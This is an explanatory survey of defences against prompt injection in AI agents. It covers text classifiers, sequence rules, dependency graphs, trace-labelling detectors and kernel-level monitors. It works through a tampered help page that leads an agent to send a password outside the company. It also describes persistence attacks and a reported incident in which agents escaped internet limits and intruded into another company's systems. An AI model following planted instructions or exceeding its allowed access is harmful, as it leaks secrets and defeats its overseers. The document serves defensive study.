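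PIGuard's results show how a benchmark can mislead a buyer. In November 2025, Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* compared open guardrails on BIPIA's email and table tasks. According to Liu, it concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. Liu's test partly supports this, since PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's attacks. But PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA examples. The attacks in Liu's test weren't among them, although they came from the same generator and were placed in the same kinds of document.

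Seeing an attack's wording in training wasn't enough to help PIGuard catch it inside a tool result. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than as parts of tool results. It caught 52.1% of the tool results containing those attacks and 55.8% of those containing attacks that were new to it. Horizon-Labs had trained on none of the benchmarks' attacks, but it had trained on many structured tool results with other instructions planted in them. It came first on both agent benchmarks but caught only 37.7% on BIPIA.

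False-alarm rates were more consistent than detection rates. Detectors that flagged a lot of harmless text on AgentDojo tended to do the same on τ-bench. But false-alarm rates on ordinary prose were a poor predictor of those on tool results. One detector flagged 1.2% of business emails and 66.9% of τ-bench's harmless tool results. A company can measure the false-alarm rate by running a filter over its own agents' past tool results, if it is confident they contain no attacks. Estimating the detection rate is harder because it requires examples of attacks that resemble future ones.

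Prompt Guard has also done well inside a working agent. Meta reports that on AgentDojo it prevented 81.2% of attacks while reducing the agent's usefulness by 3%. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the LlamaFirewall paper, reports that attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without protection and 3.3% with Prompt Guard 2. The full LlamaFirewall system, which adds a second model to check the agent's steps against the user's goal, reduced the rate to 1.7%. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, however, and published filters have performed far worse against attackers who adapt to them, so Liu treats every detection rate in the study as an upper bound.

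### Harm that the text does not contain

Some attacks leave nothing suspicious in the text, so even better classifiers would miss them. Kim and colleagues list malicious packages among the attacks that contain no instructions for the model. Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to install such a package. The installer downloads it and runs its hostile code, and the model receives a line confirming that the installation succeeded. A text check could examine the employee's request, the tool call and the result, and correctly find all three harmless. The hostile code never passes through the model, so no threshold would catch it. The same was true of the email tool that secretly copied messages to an outside address.

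Meta's documentation describes a milder case, in which a coding agent copies an insecure database query from a popular web page. Nobody planted the query as an attack, and Prompt Guard lets the page through. CodeShield, a separate component of LlamaFirewall, analyses the code an agent writes and rejects the query until the agent fixes it. This works because the insecure code appears in the model's output, where a suitable check can find it.

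In other cases the relevant text is available, but whether it is hostile depends on what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues point out that users often ask agents to act on what they find, for example by following the steps in a configuration file, which makes an instruction inside a tool result part of the task. If an employee asks the assistant to carry out any reasonable requests in customers' notes, a request for a new delivery address is legitimate. If the employee only asked for the order's status, the assistant shouldn't act on the same note. A classifier that receives only the note can't distinguish the two cases.

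A judge that also receives the employee's request has a better chance, though it still can't verify that the customer wrote the note. Adding the request to a classifier's input may not help. When Liu did this with the detector Sheltron, its recall on AgentDojo at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's makers hadn't documented that use, so it may not have been trained on such input.

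Wang and colleagues also found that some defences score well on existing benchmarks by suppressing outside text. This makes an agent safe but unable to do jobs that depend on that text. Among the eight defences they tested, the text filters were efficient but gave weak protection against more sophisticated attacks. None of the eight combined strong security with high usefulness and low delay.

### The case for a cheap, early check

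Despite these gaps, text checks have practical advantages. In Meta's measurements on a data-centre graphics processor, the small Prompt Guard took 19 milliseconds to check a 512-token segment and the large one took 92. In Liu's agent tests, neither version flagged more than 0.6% of harmless tool results on either benchmark at its default threshold. Text checks can also block a hostile page before the model reads it, which may prevent an unwanted payment or a deleted file.

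Many attackers also don't try very hard. Meta says in the 2024 model card for the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, that less motivated attackers usually fall back on common techniques that are easy to detect. An attacker who gets past the filter still has to get past the model's own training, and repeated detections can help a security team identify persistent attackers. Meta gives no figure for how many real attacks are this crude, but the argument seems sound for a public chatbot that receives the same copied text from hundreds of people. It is weaker for a company facing one attacker who has carefully prepared a single document.

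Liu recommends using a detector as a filter alongside other defences. Attacks that the filter misses can only be detected from what the agent does next.

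## Judging the sequence of an agent's actions

A single action rarely shows whether an agent is under attack, because agents routinely read files and send web requests. Cisco, the networking and security company, argues that attacks on agents unfold over many ordinary, permitted steps, and that most current defences weren't built to connect them. Several research groups and companies now offer detectors designed to link these steps. The detectors differ in how much of the agent's trace they need and how much they must infer from it.

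### What a trace contains

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant built for technical staff to find out why last night's stock import failed and post a short explanation in the team's chat. Along the way, the assistant opens a help page that someone has tampered with. The trace contains six tool calls.

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the import log | The supplier's server refused the connection |
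| 2 | Open the help page linked in the log | Advice on connection errors, and a passage asking for the settings file to be sent to an outside address |
| 3 | Read the import's settings file | Server names, options and a password |
| 4 | Run the connection test | The test fails in the same way |
| 5 | Send the settings file to the outside address | Accepted |
| 6 | Post an explanation in the team's chat | Posted |

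The assistant has permission for all six calls. It needs the settings file to diagnose the fault, and it needs web requests because many suppliers' systems rely on them. But step 5 sends a password outside the company, which nobody asked for. The employee then receives a correct explanation and has no reason to look further.

A real record has more fields than this table. Superagent's *rule language*, the documentation for a tool that checks agents' activity against rules, lists event fields for the time, the session, the model and its provider, any sub-agent involved, how long the action took and whether it needed approval.

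A step can also start other steps. The connection test at step 4 is a program that opens a connection, and a tool server may run three database queries to answer one tool call. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, records each operation as a "span". Each span has its own identifier, the identifier of the span that started it, and a trace identifier shared by every span in the run. An investigator can therefore trace the connection back through the test and the tool call to the employee's request.

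OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add common names for details such as the model, the number of tokens, the tool and the tool-call identifier, so one monitoring program can read traces from agents by different makers. The conventions make the text of messages, arguments and results optional because it is often confidential. If a company leaves that text out, its trace of the import job shows a web request at step 5 but neither the address nor the file, and most of the detectors described below would have little data to analyze.

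Even a detailed trace can be incomplete. Superagent warns that an event recorded before an action shows only what the agent requested, not whether the action happened. The tool-call identifier may link the request to a later result, but some integrations record only one of the two. Some OpenTelemetry sources, for example, record a command's result but not the request. A rule that looks only for requests would never match data from these sources, and the lack of alerts could be mistaken for a lack of threats.

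### Rules about order

The simplest way to judge a sequence of actions is to write a rule that describes a suspicious order of events. Cisco released a system for this, Project Quarry, as open source in late October 2026. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a rule language for attacks that emerge only across a series of individually harmless actions. Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* compares it with Snort, YARA and Sigma, three older formats that security teams use to share descriptions of suspicious network traffic, malicious files and log entries.

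Goodtech gives an example that closely fits the import job. An agent may read a credentials file and may contact an outside server, but Quarry raises an alert if the agent contacts the server within four steps after the read. In the import job, the agent reads the secret at step 3 and contacts an outside server at step 5, so the rule matches.

Quarry turns each rule into a finite-state automaton, which is a set of states with fixed conditions for moving between them. For this rule, the automaton starts in a waiting state and stays there through steps 1 and 2. Reading the settings file at step 3 moves it to a second state, where it counts the steps that follow. The connection test at step 4 doesn't change that state, and the request at step 5 completes the pattern. If four steps had passed without an outside request, the automaton would have gone back to waiting. Quarry builds these automata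 when it loads the rules, which exposes a mistake in a rule before any traces arrive.

A rule based on order alone would also match many harmless runs. An agent that reads the settings and then downloads a manual from the supplier's website has read a secret and contacted an outside server within four steps. Widening the window would connect more distant steps but also produce more of these false matches. Quarry can narrow a rule by combining the order with other evidence. According to *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру* (Antipov, 2026), trained classifiers and language models assess whether text looks like a suspicious instruction, while exact checks handle commands, matching strings and the order of operations. A stricter rule for the import job might require a suspicious passage before the file read and the web request. It would ignore the harmless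 download but miss the theft whenever the classifier misjudged the help page.

Each match includes the operations and text fragments that triggered it, so an analyst would receive steps 3 and 5 instead of only a score. Quarry works on stored logs as well as running agents and leaves any blocking to other software. Cisco already uses it in its commercial product AI Defense.

There is little evidence that Quarry's rules catch real attacks. Antipov illustrates the problem with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got around limits on their internet access during a test, found exposed credentials and spent about two and a half days inside the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Specialists later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which looked like ordinary operations. Cisco has not run Quarry on the incident's logs. Its staff used the published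 timeline to work out where rules could have matched. This is much easier, because someone who already knows how an intrusion happened can nearly always write rules that describe it.

A much smaller project provides a little more evidence on false alarms. prodnull's *Evaluation Results* reports running sequence rules over 208,127 real coding-agent sessions. One rule produced five false alarms (0.0024%), and another produced none. The same project's text checks flagged 43% of harmless tool results from an unfamiliar source. These are the developer's own figures, and a rule that rarely matches anything can easily have a low false-alarm rate. Still, they suggest that a narrowly written rule about the order of actions can run on ordinary coding work without producing an unmanageable number of alerts.

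Rule collections tend to have low recall. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* describes an open set of detection rules that match patterns in text. Every rule passed its own tests, but the set caught between 0% and 5% of attacks on five outside benchmarks because reworded attacks no longer matched the patterns. Rules about the order of actions are less sensitive to wording, since an agent stealing a file still has to read it and then send it. But these rules can also pass all their tests and miss attacks their writers didn't anticipate.

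### Following data and influence through the run

The rule in the last example can't determine whether the file read at step 3 is what left at step 5. Program analysis is a well-developed technique for answering this kind of question about code by tracing how values move through it. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, applies the technique to agents. The system treats a trace as a program, with each tool call and each round of the model's reasoning as a function.

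AgentArmor first builds a control-flow graph of a run, which records the order of events and which earlier text led to which action. It then builds a data-flow graph, which records where each piece of data came from and where it went, and merges the two into a program dependency graph. It splits every tool call into the tool and its individual arguments, so at step 5 the outside address and the attached file are separate nodes. The graph traces the address back to the help page and the file back to the settings.

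The graph needs some facts that the trace doesn't contain, such as that a certain file holds secrets or that a certain tool sends data outside the company. A "property registry" supplies them. Finally, a type system, which in programming is a set of rules about what kinds of value may go where, labels each node for confidentiality and integrity (how far the system can trust the data) and checks the labels against a policy. A sensible policy would reject step 5 on both counts, because secret data is about to flow into an outgoing request and an untrusted web page chose the destination.

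The harmless download of a manual would pass this check because no edge in the graph leads from the password to the request. The check also runs before each tool call, so it could stop step 5 instead of reporting it afterwards.

This analysis is reliable only if the edges are right. In an ordinary program, an analyst can read in the code that one variable is copied into another, but no such code shows how an agent's model used its inputs. The model received the log, the help page and the settings together and then produced a tool call, so AgentArmor's dependency analyser has to infer which of them the call depended on. This is easy for an address that appears only on the help page. It is harder to decide whether the page or the employee's request led the agent to send anything at all. Similarly, the ByteDance researchers note that an agent cloning a code repository might be following the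 user's command or a line in a README file it had just opened.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, AgentArmor cut the share of successful attacks to 3% on average, and the agent's usefulness fell by only about 1%. It outperformed all but one of the seven defences in the comparison. The exception retrains the model, which costs extra and isn't possible for everyone.

An attack success rate of 3% means little without the rate for an undefended agent, which isn't always high. The AgentDrift paper, described below, cites an undefended agent of the GPT-4o class that carried out 13.2% of AgentDojo's injections. It also cites a finding that cleaning up incoming text with a simple filter eliminated successful attacks on four public agent benchmarks. AgentArmor's small loss of usefulness calls for the same caution as other results on such benchmarks, because suppressing outside text does little to reduce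 an agent's usefulness there. Wang and colleagues at ByteDance say that their design is insensitive to attackers who adapt to it, but results on a fixed benchmark can't support a claim that strong.

AgentArmor also assumes that tools do what their specifications say, so its graph would not show the malicious email tool sending copies to an outsider.

### Labelling each step

To train or test a detector that reads whole traces, researchers need traces in which someone has marked where the attack came in and which actions it caused. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, built a collection of 12,536 such runs with 71,024 steps, so a run has between five and six steps on average. Every step carries one of four labels:

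- B, for benign, marks a step that serves the user's task.
- I, for injection point, marks a step whose result contains a planted instruction that the agent later acts on.
- H, for hijacked, marks an action that serves the attacker's goal.
- F, for failed injection, marks a step whose result contains a planted instruction that the agent refuses.

In the import job, opening the help page gets an I, though the agent did nothing wrong by opening it. Reading the settings at step 3 gets a B because the diagnosis required it, and sending the file gets an H. The whole run is labelled BIBBHB.

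Labels in the collection can occur only in certain orders. In the table, a plus sign means that the preceding label occurs one or more times. The last column shows how often a simple statistical model recognised each kind of successful attack using only surface features of the trace.

| Kind of run | Permitted order | Recall of the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, or harmless but suspicious-looking | B⁺ | Not an attack |
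| Full hijack | B⁺ I H⁺ | 88.0% |
| Partial hijack, after which the agent recovers | B⁺ I, then one or two H, then B⁺ | 8.2% |
| Delayed execution | B⁺ I B⁺ H B⁺ | 23.1% |
| Failed attack | B⁺ F B⁺ | Not a successful attack |

The import job is a delayed execution. After reading the page, the agent continues the user's task, takes one harmful action, and then returns to the task. The simple model did well when the agent served the attacker until the end of the run, but badly when only one or two of many steps were harmful, and a person skimming a log would probably also struggle with those cases.

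I and F differ in what the agent does after reading the planted text. If the agent had read the same help page but declined to send the file, the trace would contain the same planted text, but the run would be labelled F and would not count as a compromise. Several earlier collections put such runs in the safe class. A separate label matters because attempts are far more common than successes. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite tests in which planted text diverted web agents from the user's goal in up to 86% of cases, while the attacker's full goal was reached in at most 16%. If a detector treated every attempt as a compromise, staff would roll back undamaged work. A resisted attempt is still useful information, because it shows that someone has tampered with the help page and another agent may follow the planted text.

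AgentDrift contains 4,000 benign runs, 5,536 successful attacks, 1,500 failed attacks and 1,500 "hard negatives", which are harmless runs with content that looks like an attack. Each run includes a short description of the user's context, including the organisation and a list of contacts. Without it, a detector couldn't tell whether forwarding a document to an address was routine collaboration or theft.

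One open language model wrote all the runs. The researchers told it what pattern each run should follow, so the labels come from those instructions rather than from someone reading the runs afterward. A program then checked that the structure matched the labels, a language model screened the results, and the researchers audited 1,200 runs by hand. The screening model was unreliable because it too misclassified the hard negatives. This is a concern for any company that plans to use a language model to label its own traces for training.

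### Training a detector on labelled runs

In *DriftNet*, the same two researchers (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describe a detector they trained on this collection. It is a small neural network that takes in a recorded run and its description of the user's world. It needs no access to the inside of the agent's model, so it can be used with commercial models whose workings are hidden.

For each step, DriftNet uses a ready-made language encoder to convert the tool, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the result into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. Four more numbers describe how the step relates to the user's world, in particular whether the action is aimed at a recipient outside it. These four don't depend on anyone's name, so the network can't use them to memorise particular people. A Transformer, the kind of network that language models use, then processes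 all the steps together. It has at most three layers and under two million adjustable parameters, so it is far smaller than the detectors in the last section.

DriftNet classifies the whole run as compromised or not and labels each step B, I, H or F. For the import job, the correct output would be "compromised" and BIBBHB. From this, the security team would know to change the password sent at step 5 and to distrust the page opened at step 2.

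The researchers held out some runs for a single final test, and no task template appeared in both training and test runs. DriftNet gave 26 wrong verdicts, missing 12 attacks and raising 14 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.983. These figures imply that the test contained roughly 760 successful attacks and that DriftNet caught over 98% of them. It flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks and 2.9% of the hard negatives.

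DriftNet did nearly as well at locating attacks, marking exactly the right injection point in 98.7% of the attacked runs. Its score for identifying hijacked steps averaged 0.979. This score is the number of steps in both the true and predicted sets divided by the number in either. If DriftNet marked steps 3 and 5 of the import job as hijacked when only step 5 was, the score would be 1/2.

DriftNet detected most brief attacks, which had been a major obstacle for the simple model. It caught 98.6% of partial hijacks and 93.2% of delayed executions, while the simple model, retrained on the same runs, caught 11.1% and 17.1%. Delayed executions, which have only one corrupted step each, still account for most of DriftNet's misses. DriftNet also assigned high confidence to its wrong predictions, so lowering the alert threshold would recover few of the missed attacks.

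In nine of the 12 missed attacks, the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction. Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute this to faults in the generated data. They are probably right, but that doesn't show how well DriftNet would perform on live traces with the same defect. A harness might shorten a long web page before storing it, or the planted text might have entered the agent's memory during an earlier run. In either case, the action at step 5 would be just as harmful, but the trace would not contain the instruction that caused it.

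### Working back from the harm

Often nobody notices an attack until something has gone wrong. Suppose the supplier reports that a stranger has logged in with the import job's password. The company can soon find out that the assistant sent the password away at step 5. It then needs to know why the assistant did that, and what else it did for the same reason.

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this kind of investigation. The system starts from a harmful tool call, goes back through the log to the most recent user request before it, and searches the part of the log in between.

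AgentTracer then draws a graph whose starting node is the user's request. Every other node is something a tool call brought in or created, such as the help page or the settings file. Each arrow represents an action and starts at the node that led the agent to take it. AgentTracer identifies that node from the agent's written reasoning. If the agent wrote before step 5 that the help page included a request for the settings, the arrow for step 5 starts at the help page.

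The next stage compares each action with what the user authorised. Requests are usually too brief for this comparison. The employee, for example, never mentioned settings files or connection tests, so AgentTracer also uses a store of knowledge about which supporting operations a task normally involves. It checks whether the type of action was authorised, whether its target was, and whether the action broke any limit the user had set. Step 5 might pass the check on type, because diagnosing an import may well involve web requests, but nothing in the request justifies the outside address as a target. Following the unauthorised arrows backward from step 5 leads to the help page, whose hostile text came in at step 2.

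Yao and colleagues use a longer attack to show why the written reasoning is needed. A user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. A planted instruction on the release page makes the agent add the attacker's access key to the user's account, look through received emails, verify the account, and clear its own working memory, while it continues the upload. An auditor notices only the cleared memory. If the investigation stopped there, the attacker would still have a working key. A graph that records only the movement of data can't connect two of the four malicious calls to the others, because those two take no arguments and so share no data with them.

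Other investigators remove suspect text and check whether the harmful action still occurs. MELON, a defence that works during the run, removes the user's task instead and compares the agent's next action with and without it. The reasoning is that an action caused by planted text will appear either way. In the import job, if the agent still tried to send the settings file without the user's import request, that would point to planted text. These methods test causes directly, whereas AgentTracer relies on the agent's account of them. But they require more model runs, and Yao and colleagues object that legitimate intermediate results can also change the outcome, which leaves the investigator with several possible causes.

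The evaluation combined logs of successful attacks from two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, with 1,800 ordinary user requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. AgentTracer found the correct injection point in 94.17% of cases, an improvement of 18 to 54% on existing methods. Of the calls it reported as part of an attack, 93.56% were correctly identified. This figure measures precision, so it doesn't count malicious calls that AgentTracer missed. Missing a malicious call is worse than reporting a harmless one if the missed call is the one that added a key.

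Investigators would look at the wrong source in about one case in 17. That error rate seems acceptable when a person will check the answer, but less so when the tool automatically blocks web pages. Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the log and that it includes the agent's reasoning. But some cloud providers hide that reasoning and some agents produce none, as Wang and colleagues at ByteDance point out. Even when the reasoning is available, it may not reflect everything that determined the action. And because the search begins at the nearest user request, it could miss a page that the agent read before the employee's latest message.

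### How far the results carry over to live agents

The table sets out what each approach needs and what evidence supports it.

| Approach | What it needs | Why it would flag step 5 | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about order (Quarry) | The sequence of calls, and a person to write the rule | An outside request soon after a secret was read | No test on the logs of the July 2026 incident |
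| Dependency graph (AgentArmor) | Full text, the agent's reasoning, and facts about tools and data | A secret is flowing to an address taken from a web page | Attack success of 3% on AgentDojo |
| Trained detector (DriftNet) | Full text, the user's contacts, and thousands of labelled runs | The step resembles hijacked steps in the training data | F1 of 0.983 on generated runs |
| Tracing back (AgentTracer) | A known harmful call and the agent's reasoning | It starts from step 5 and looks for the cause | 94.17% of injection points found |

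The published scores can't be used to rank these approaches, because each comes from a different test. DriftNet's score looks the most impressive but should probably be treated with the most caution, because the same model wrote both its training runs and its test runs. Using separate task templates for training and testing prevents the crudest kind of memorising, but any patterns peculiar to the generator still appear in both sets. PIGuard had a similar problem, having trained on examples from the same generator as its test attacks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured one such pattern in DriftNet's data. The invented users and organisations weren't spread evenly between attacked and harmless runs, and a simple look-up of those identities could tell the two apart with 86% accuracy. They also found that the attackers' goals clustered in a few families.

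DriftNet's text encoding can contain those identities, though its four numbers about the user's world can't, so some of the score may come from this shortcut. The shortcut can't explain the whole score, because knowing which company a run belongs to doesn't reveal which step was hijacked, and DriftNet identified the right step nearly as often as it reached the right verdict. The researchers claim only that a small detector can learn the task on this benchmark.

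Success on one collection of traces is also weak evidence of success on another. In earlier work cited in the DriftNet paper, leading language models reached an F1 of only 76.7% when judging whether whole traces were safe. That test was different, so the 22-point gap between DriftNet and those models doesn't measure how much better DriftNet is. A fair comparison would test both on traces that neither's developers helped make.

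Successful attacks would also be rarer in live use than in AgentDrift, where they make up 44% of cases. If the test runs had the same mix, DriftNet's 14 false alarms imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, if one live run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, DriftNet would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 runs and raise about 1,500 false alarms. Roughly one alert in 16 would be real. A narrow rule with a false-alarm rate like prodnull's would raise only two or three false alarms in the same runs, but it would catch only the attacks that fit its pattern.

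Real runs can also be far longer than the three to 11 steps that DriftNet handles. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, notes that the actions reconstructed after the Hugging Face incident were spread over four and a half days. A detector that examined such a record a few steps at a time would miss the connection between finding a credential one day and using it the next.

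That incident poses a more basic problem for detectors built around planted text, because Antipov's account doesn't mention any hostile instruction that steered OpenAI's agents. AgentDrift has no label for a harmful action without an injection point before it, and AgentTracer would search for an entry point that might not exist. A rule about reading credentials and then contacting an outside system works the same way whatever the cause, so such rules are worth keeping even if trained detectors improve. StepShield, another collection, covers coding agents that go wrong by themselves. It contains 9,429 runs and marks the step where each harmful run began to go wrong. It leaves out prompt injection, so for now a detector trained on AgentDrift or StepShield alone would have seen only one of the two kinds of failure.

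All four approaches also rely on the trace to show what each tool did. If someone had altered the connection test at step 4 to send the password out, the trace of that step would look the same. Only the operating system's records would show the extra connection.

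## Watching processes, files and connections on the machine

An altered connection test could hide a theft from the harness, but it couldn't send the password anywhere without going through the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the machine's files, memory and network. Programs make requests to it through system calls, which the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". On Linux, a program uses the call execve to run another program, openat to open a file and connect to reach another computer. A recorder in the kernel would log the altered test starting, opening the settings file and making two connections, one to the supplier's server and one to the attacker's.

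To add such a recorder, developers used to have to either persuade the Linux community to change the kernel and wait years for the new version to spread, or write a kernel module, which risked corrupting the system. The *eBPF Documentation* describes a third way. A developer attaches a small program to a hook, which is a point in the kernel or in an application, and the program runs whenever execution reaches that point. Before it can run, a verifier checks that it will always finish and won't access memory outside its bounds, but doesn't assess what the program is for. Loading an eBPF program normally requires administrator rights, so an agent running under an ordinary account shouldn't be able to interfere with the recorder.

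Kernel records have two large gaps. They don't include the purpose of an action, so a process that writes a script to analyse sales data looks the same as one that writes a script to steal it. They also cover only one machine. When the order assistant changes the address on order 4471 through a tool server on another computer, the kernel on the machine running the harness records an encrypted connection to that server but not the address change.

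### Linking the model's replies to system calls

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to close the first gap by recording the agent's exchanges with its model as well as its system calls. These exchanges are usually encrypted, so AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the functions in the agent's encryption library that send and receive data, and copies the text just before encryption or just after decryption. The agent's own code doesn't have to change.

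Other eBPF programs record the processes that start, the files they open and the connections they make. A busy machine produces far too many of these events to keep, so a filter in the kernel passes on only those from the agent and every process it started, directly or indirectly.

AgentSight then uses three signals to join two streams that share no identifier. Suppose the model's reply at step 4 of the import job contains an instruction for the harness to run the connection test.

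- **Process ancestry.** AgentSight records which process started which, so it can trace the test, and anything the test starts, back to the agent.
- **Closeness in time.** If the test starts within a short window after the model's reply, set at 100 to 500 milliseconds, AgentSight takes the reply as its likely cause.
- **Matching words.** AgentSight compares file names, web addresses and commands in the reply with the arguments of later system calls. The name of the test appears in both.

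These signals together don't establish causes definitively, although Zheng and colleagues say they do. Every process in the run descends from the agent, so ancestry alone can't show which of several replies led to an action. Two unrelated events can also fall within the same half-second. The altered test's second connection would match on ancestry and perhaps on time, but the attacker's address appears nowhere in the model's reply. That mismatch is only a weak reason for suspicion, because programs often contact servers that nobody has named.

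After AgentSight links the events, it sends a log of them to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. The second model returns an explanation and a confidence score. It runs separately from the agent, so a slow analysis doesn't delay the agent, but the damage may be done before the analysis arrives. The log can contain the attacker's text, which exposes the second model to prompt injection too.

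Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do three jobs with and without AgentSight, three times each. With AgentSight, studying a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code took 4.9% longer and compiling the repository took 0.4% longer. The paper's headline figure of less than 3% is the average of the three. The 4.9% slowdown amounts to 1.1 seconds, and much of that could be chance, because the agent varies from run to run and there were only three runs.

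The evidence that AgentSight can detect an attack comes from one case study. The researchers asked a coding agent to download and build a software project. The project's README file directed the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent then read the machine's file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which covered the whole attack. The second model gave a high-confidence attack score and explained that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal. This case shows that the method can work, but it doesn't establish a detection rate. Zheng and colleagues also didn't report how often the second model would raise an alarm over a harmless build. Larger jobs would give that model much more to read. In another of their cases, six coding agents working together left 3,153 events after merging.

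According to the documentation for version 1.0.29, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight* needs administrator rights for eBPF recording. Some agents, including Claude Code, have the encryption library built into their own program file, so AgentSight has to find the right functions there. It can't trace the code editor Cursor through eBPF, so it reads the session files that Cursor saves. The resulting record relies on Cursor's own account of its activity, unlike a recording made in the kernel. The captured data can include prompts, replies and the addresses of other systems, so a company that installs AgentSight to protect its secrets may also create another file that contains them.

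### Labels that stay with files

Some attacks continue after the agent has stopped. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and adds it to the machine's regularly scheduled tasks. An hour later, the system's scheduler starts the script, which connects to the attacker's computer. The scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight's filter would discard its events, and the hour's delay is far longer than a half-second window.

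AgentLoupe, which its developers presented at a workshop in autumn 2026, also captures decrypted model traffic, but it gives each new, independent prompt a number, which the kernel passes along as a label. Any process the agent starts inherits the label. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe labels the file too, and any process that later opens or runs the file receives the label. Labels can also pass between processes over a network connection. In the example, the label passes from the agent to the script, then to the process that the scheduler starts, and then to the outgoing connection. Every recorded event carries its label, so nobody has to infer from timing or similar wording which prompt led to it.

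Bao and colleagues tested this attack and recorded 165 log entries over five exchanges with the model. The labels linked the late network connection to the exchange that had produced the script. In a second test, one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file that coding agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it while handling an ordinary request. The label on the file linked the two sessions. An investigator could use the same method to find what wrote a poisoned memory entry, if the memory is a file on the monitored machine. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, but they leave a side-by-side comparison on such attacks to future work.

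Labels can spread so widely that they no longer distinguish anything. If every process that opens a labelled file passes the label on to whatever it writes, much of the machine may soon carry it. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a fresh label for each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels spread too far or aren't passed on when they should be.

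They did measure the slowdown, again with Claude Code but using a newer model on a different machine. The table gives average completion times over five runs.

| Task | No monitor | AgentSight | AgentLoupe with labels not passed on | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | 167.1 s | 174.7 s (+4.5%) | 170.0 s (+1.7%) | 174.7 s (+4.5%) |
| Writing code | 100.4 s | 102.9 s (+2.5%) | 103.5 s (+3.1%) | 108.4 s (+8.0%) |
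| Compiling | 23.0 s | 23.4 s (+1.7%) | 23.0 s (−0.1%) | 24.8 s (+7.7%) |

Most of AgentLoupe's overhead during compilation comes from passing labels, since compiling involves many system calls and few exchanges with the model. One of the average times with monitoring is slightly shorter than the average without it, so differences of a percent or two in this table are probably not meaningful.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate system that also passes marks through files. It doesn't capture prompts, so a mark shows only that a file or process is somehow connected to a monitored agent. The researchers tested one scripted chain of events, in which an unrelated program read a file that the agent's script had written and renamed. They ran it 30 times for each combination of two ways of storing the marks and two kinds of machine, and recovered the full chain in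 all 120 runs. The slowdown was between 0.2% and 3.5%. These results are good evidence that the system tracks this chain reliably, but weak evidence about other chains. The system also doesn't record some ways of using files, such as mapping a file directly into memory.

Agent-Warden's marks on files disappear when the machine restarts, and sometimes earlier if the kernel runs short of memory. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel memory, so a restart would presumably erase them too. A planted file that goes unread for weeks could easily lose its label in that time.

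### How many attacks a kernel monitor has stopped

Neither AgentSight nor AgentLoupe has a published detection rate, but a related system, Argus, does. Argus, described in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026), uses eBPF to compare an agent's actions with its user's request. It accepts text as the request only if the text matches something the user supplied, for example at the keyboard, so text from a web page can't pass as the user's. A language model then lists the files and servers the request names, and what the request allows the agent to do with each.

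Argus lets the agent read files and start programs, and checks those actions afterward. It pauses riskier operations, such as sending data or changing files outside the working folder, while it checks whether to allow them. It resolves clear cases through simple comparisons with the list and uses a second language model for the rest. Argus also marks any process that has opened a sensitive file, and the mark spreads to other processes much as AgentLoupe's labels do. A marked process may send data freely only to destinations in the user's request.

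The import job would be a hard case for Argus. The employee asked why the import had failed and named no servers. If the company had listed the settings file as sensitive, reading it at step 3 would mark the assistant and every command it ran from then on. Argus would have to send at least three later connections to the judge: the test of the supplier's server at step 4, the theft at step 5, and the harmless post to the team's chat at step 6. Even with complete kernel records, the outcome would depend on how the judge, a language model, assessed these connections.

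Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with four models. They used an agent that acts only by running commands, which suits a kernel monitor. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of five attempts.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
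| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

On average, 74.1% of attacks failed with Argus running, but this overstates Argus's effect because it includes attacks that the model would have refused anyway. Argus halved the number of successful attacks for Sonnet and cut it by about a third for GLM. The 38.9% figure for GPT-5.1 includes 15 additional attacks, all of which failed, that the other figures in the table leave out. Without them, it would be about 44%.

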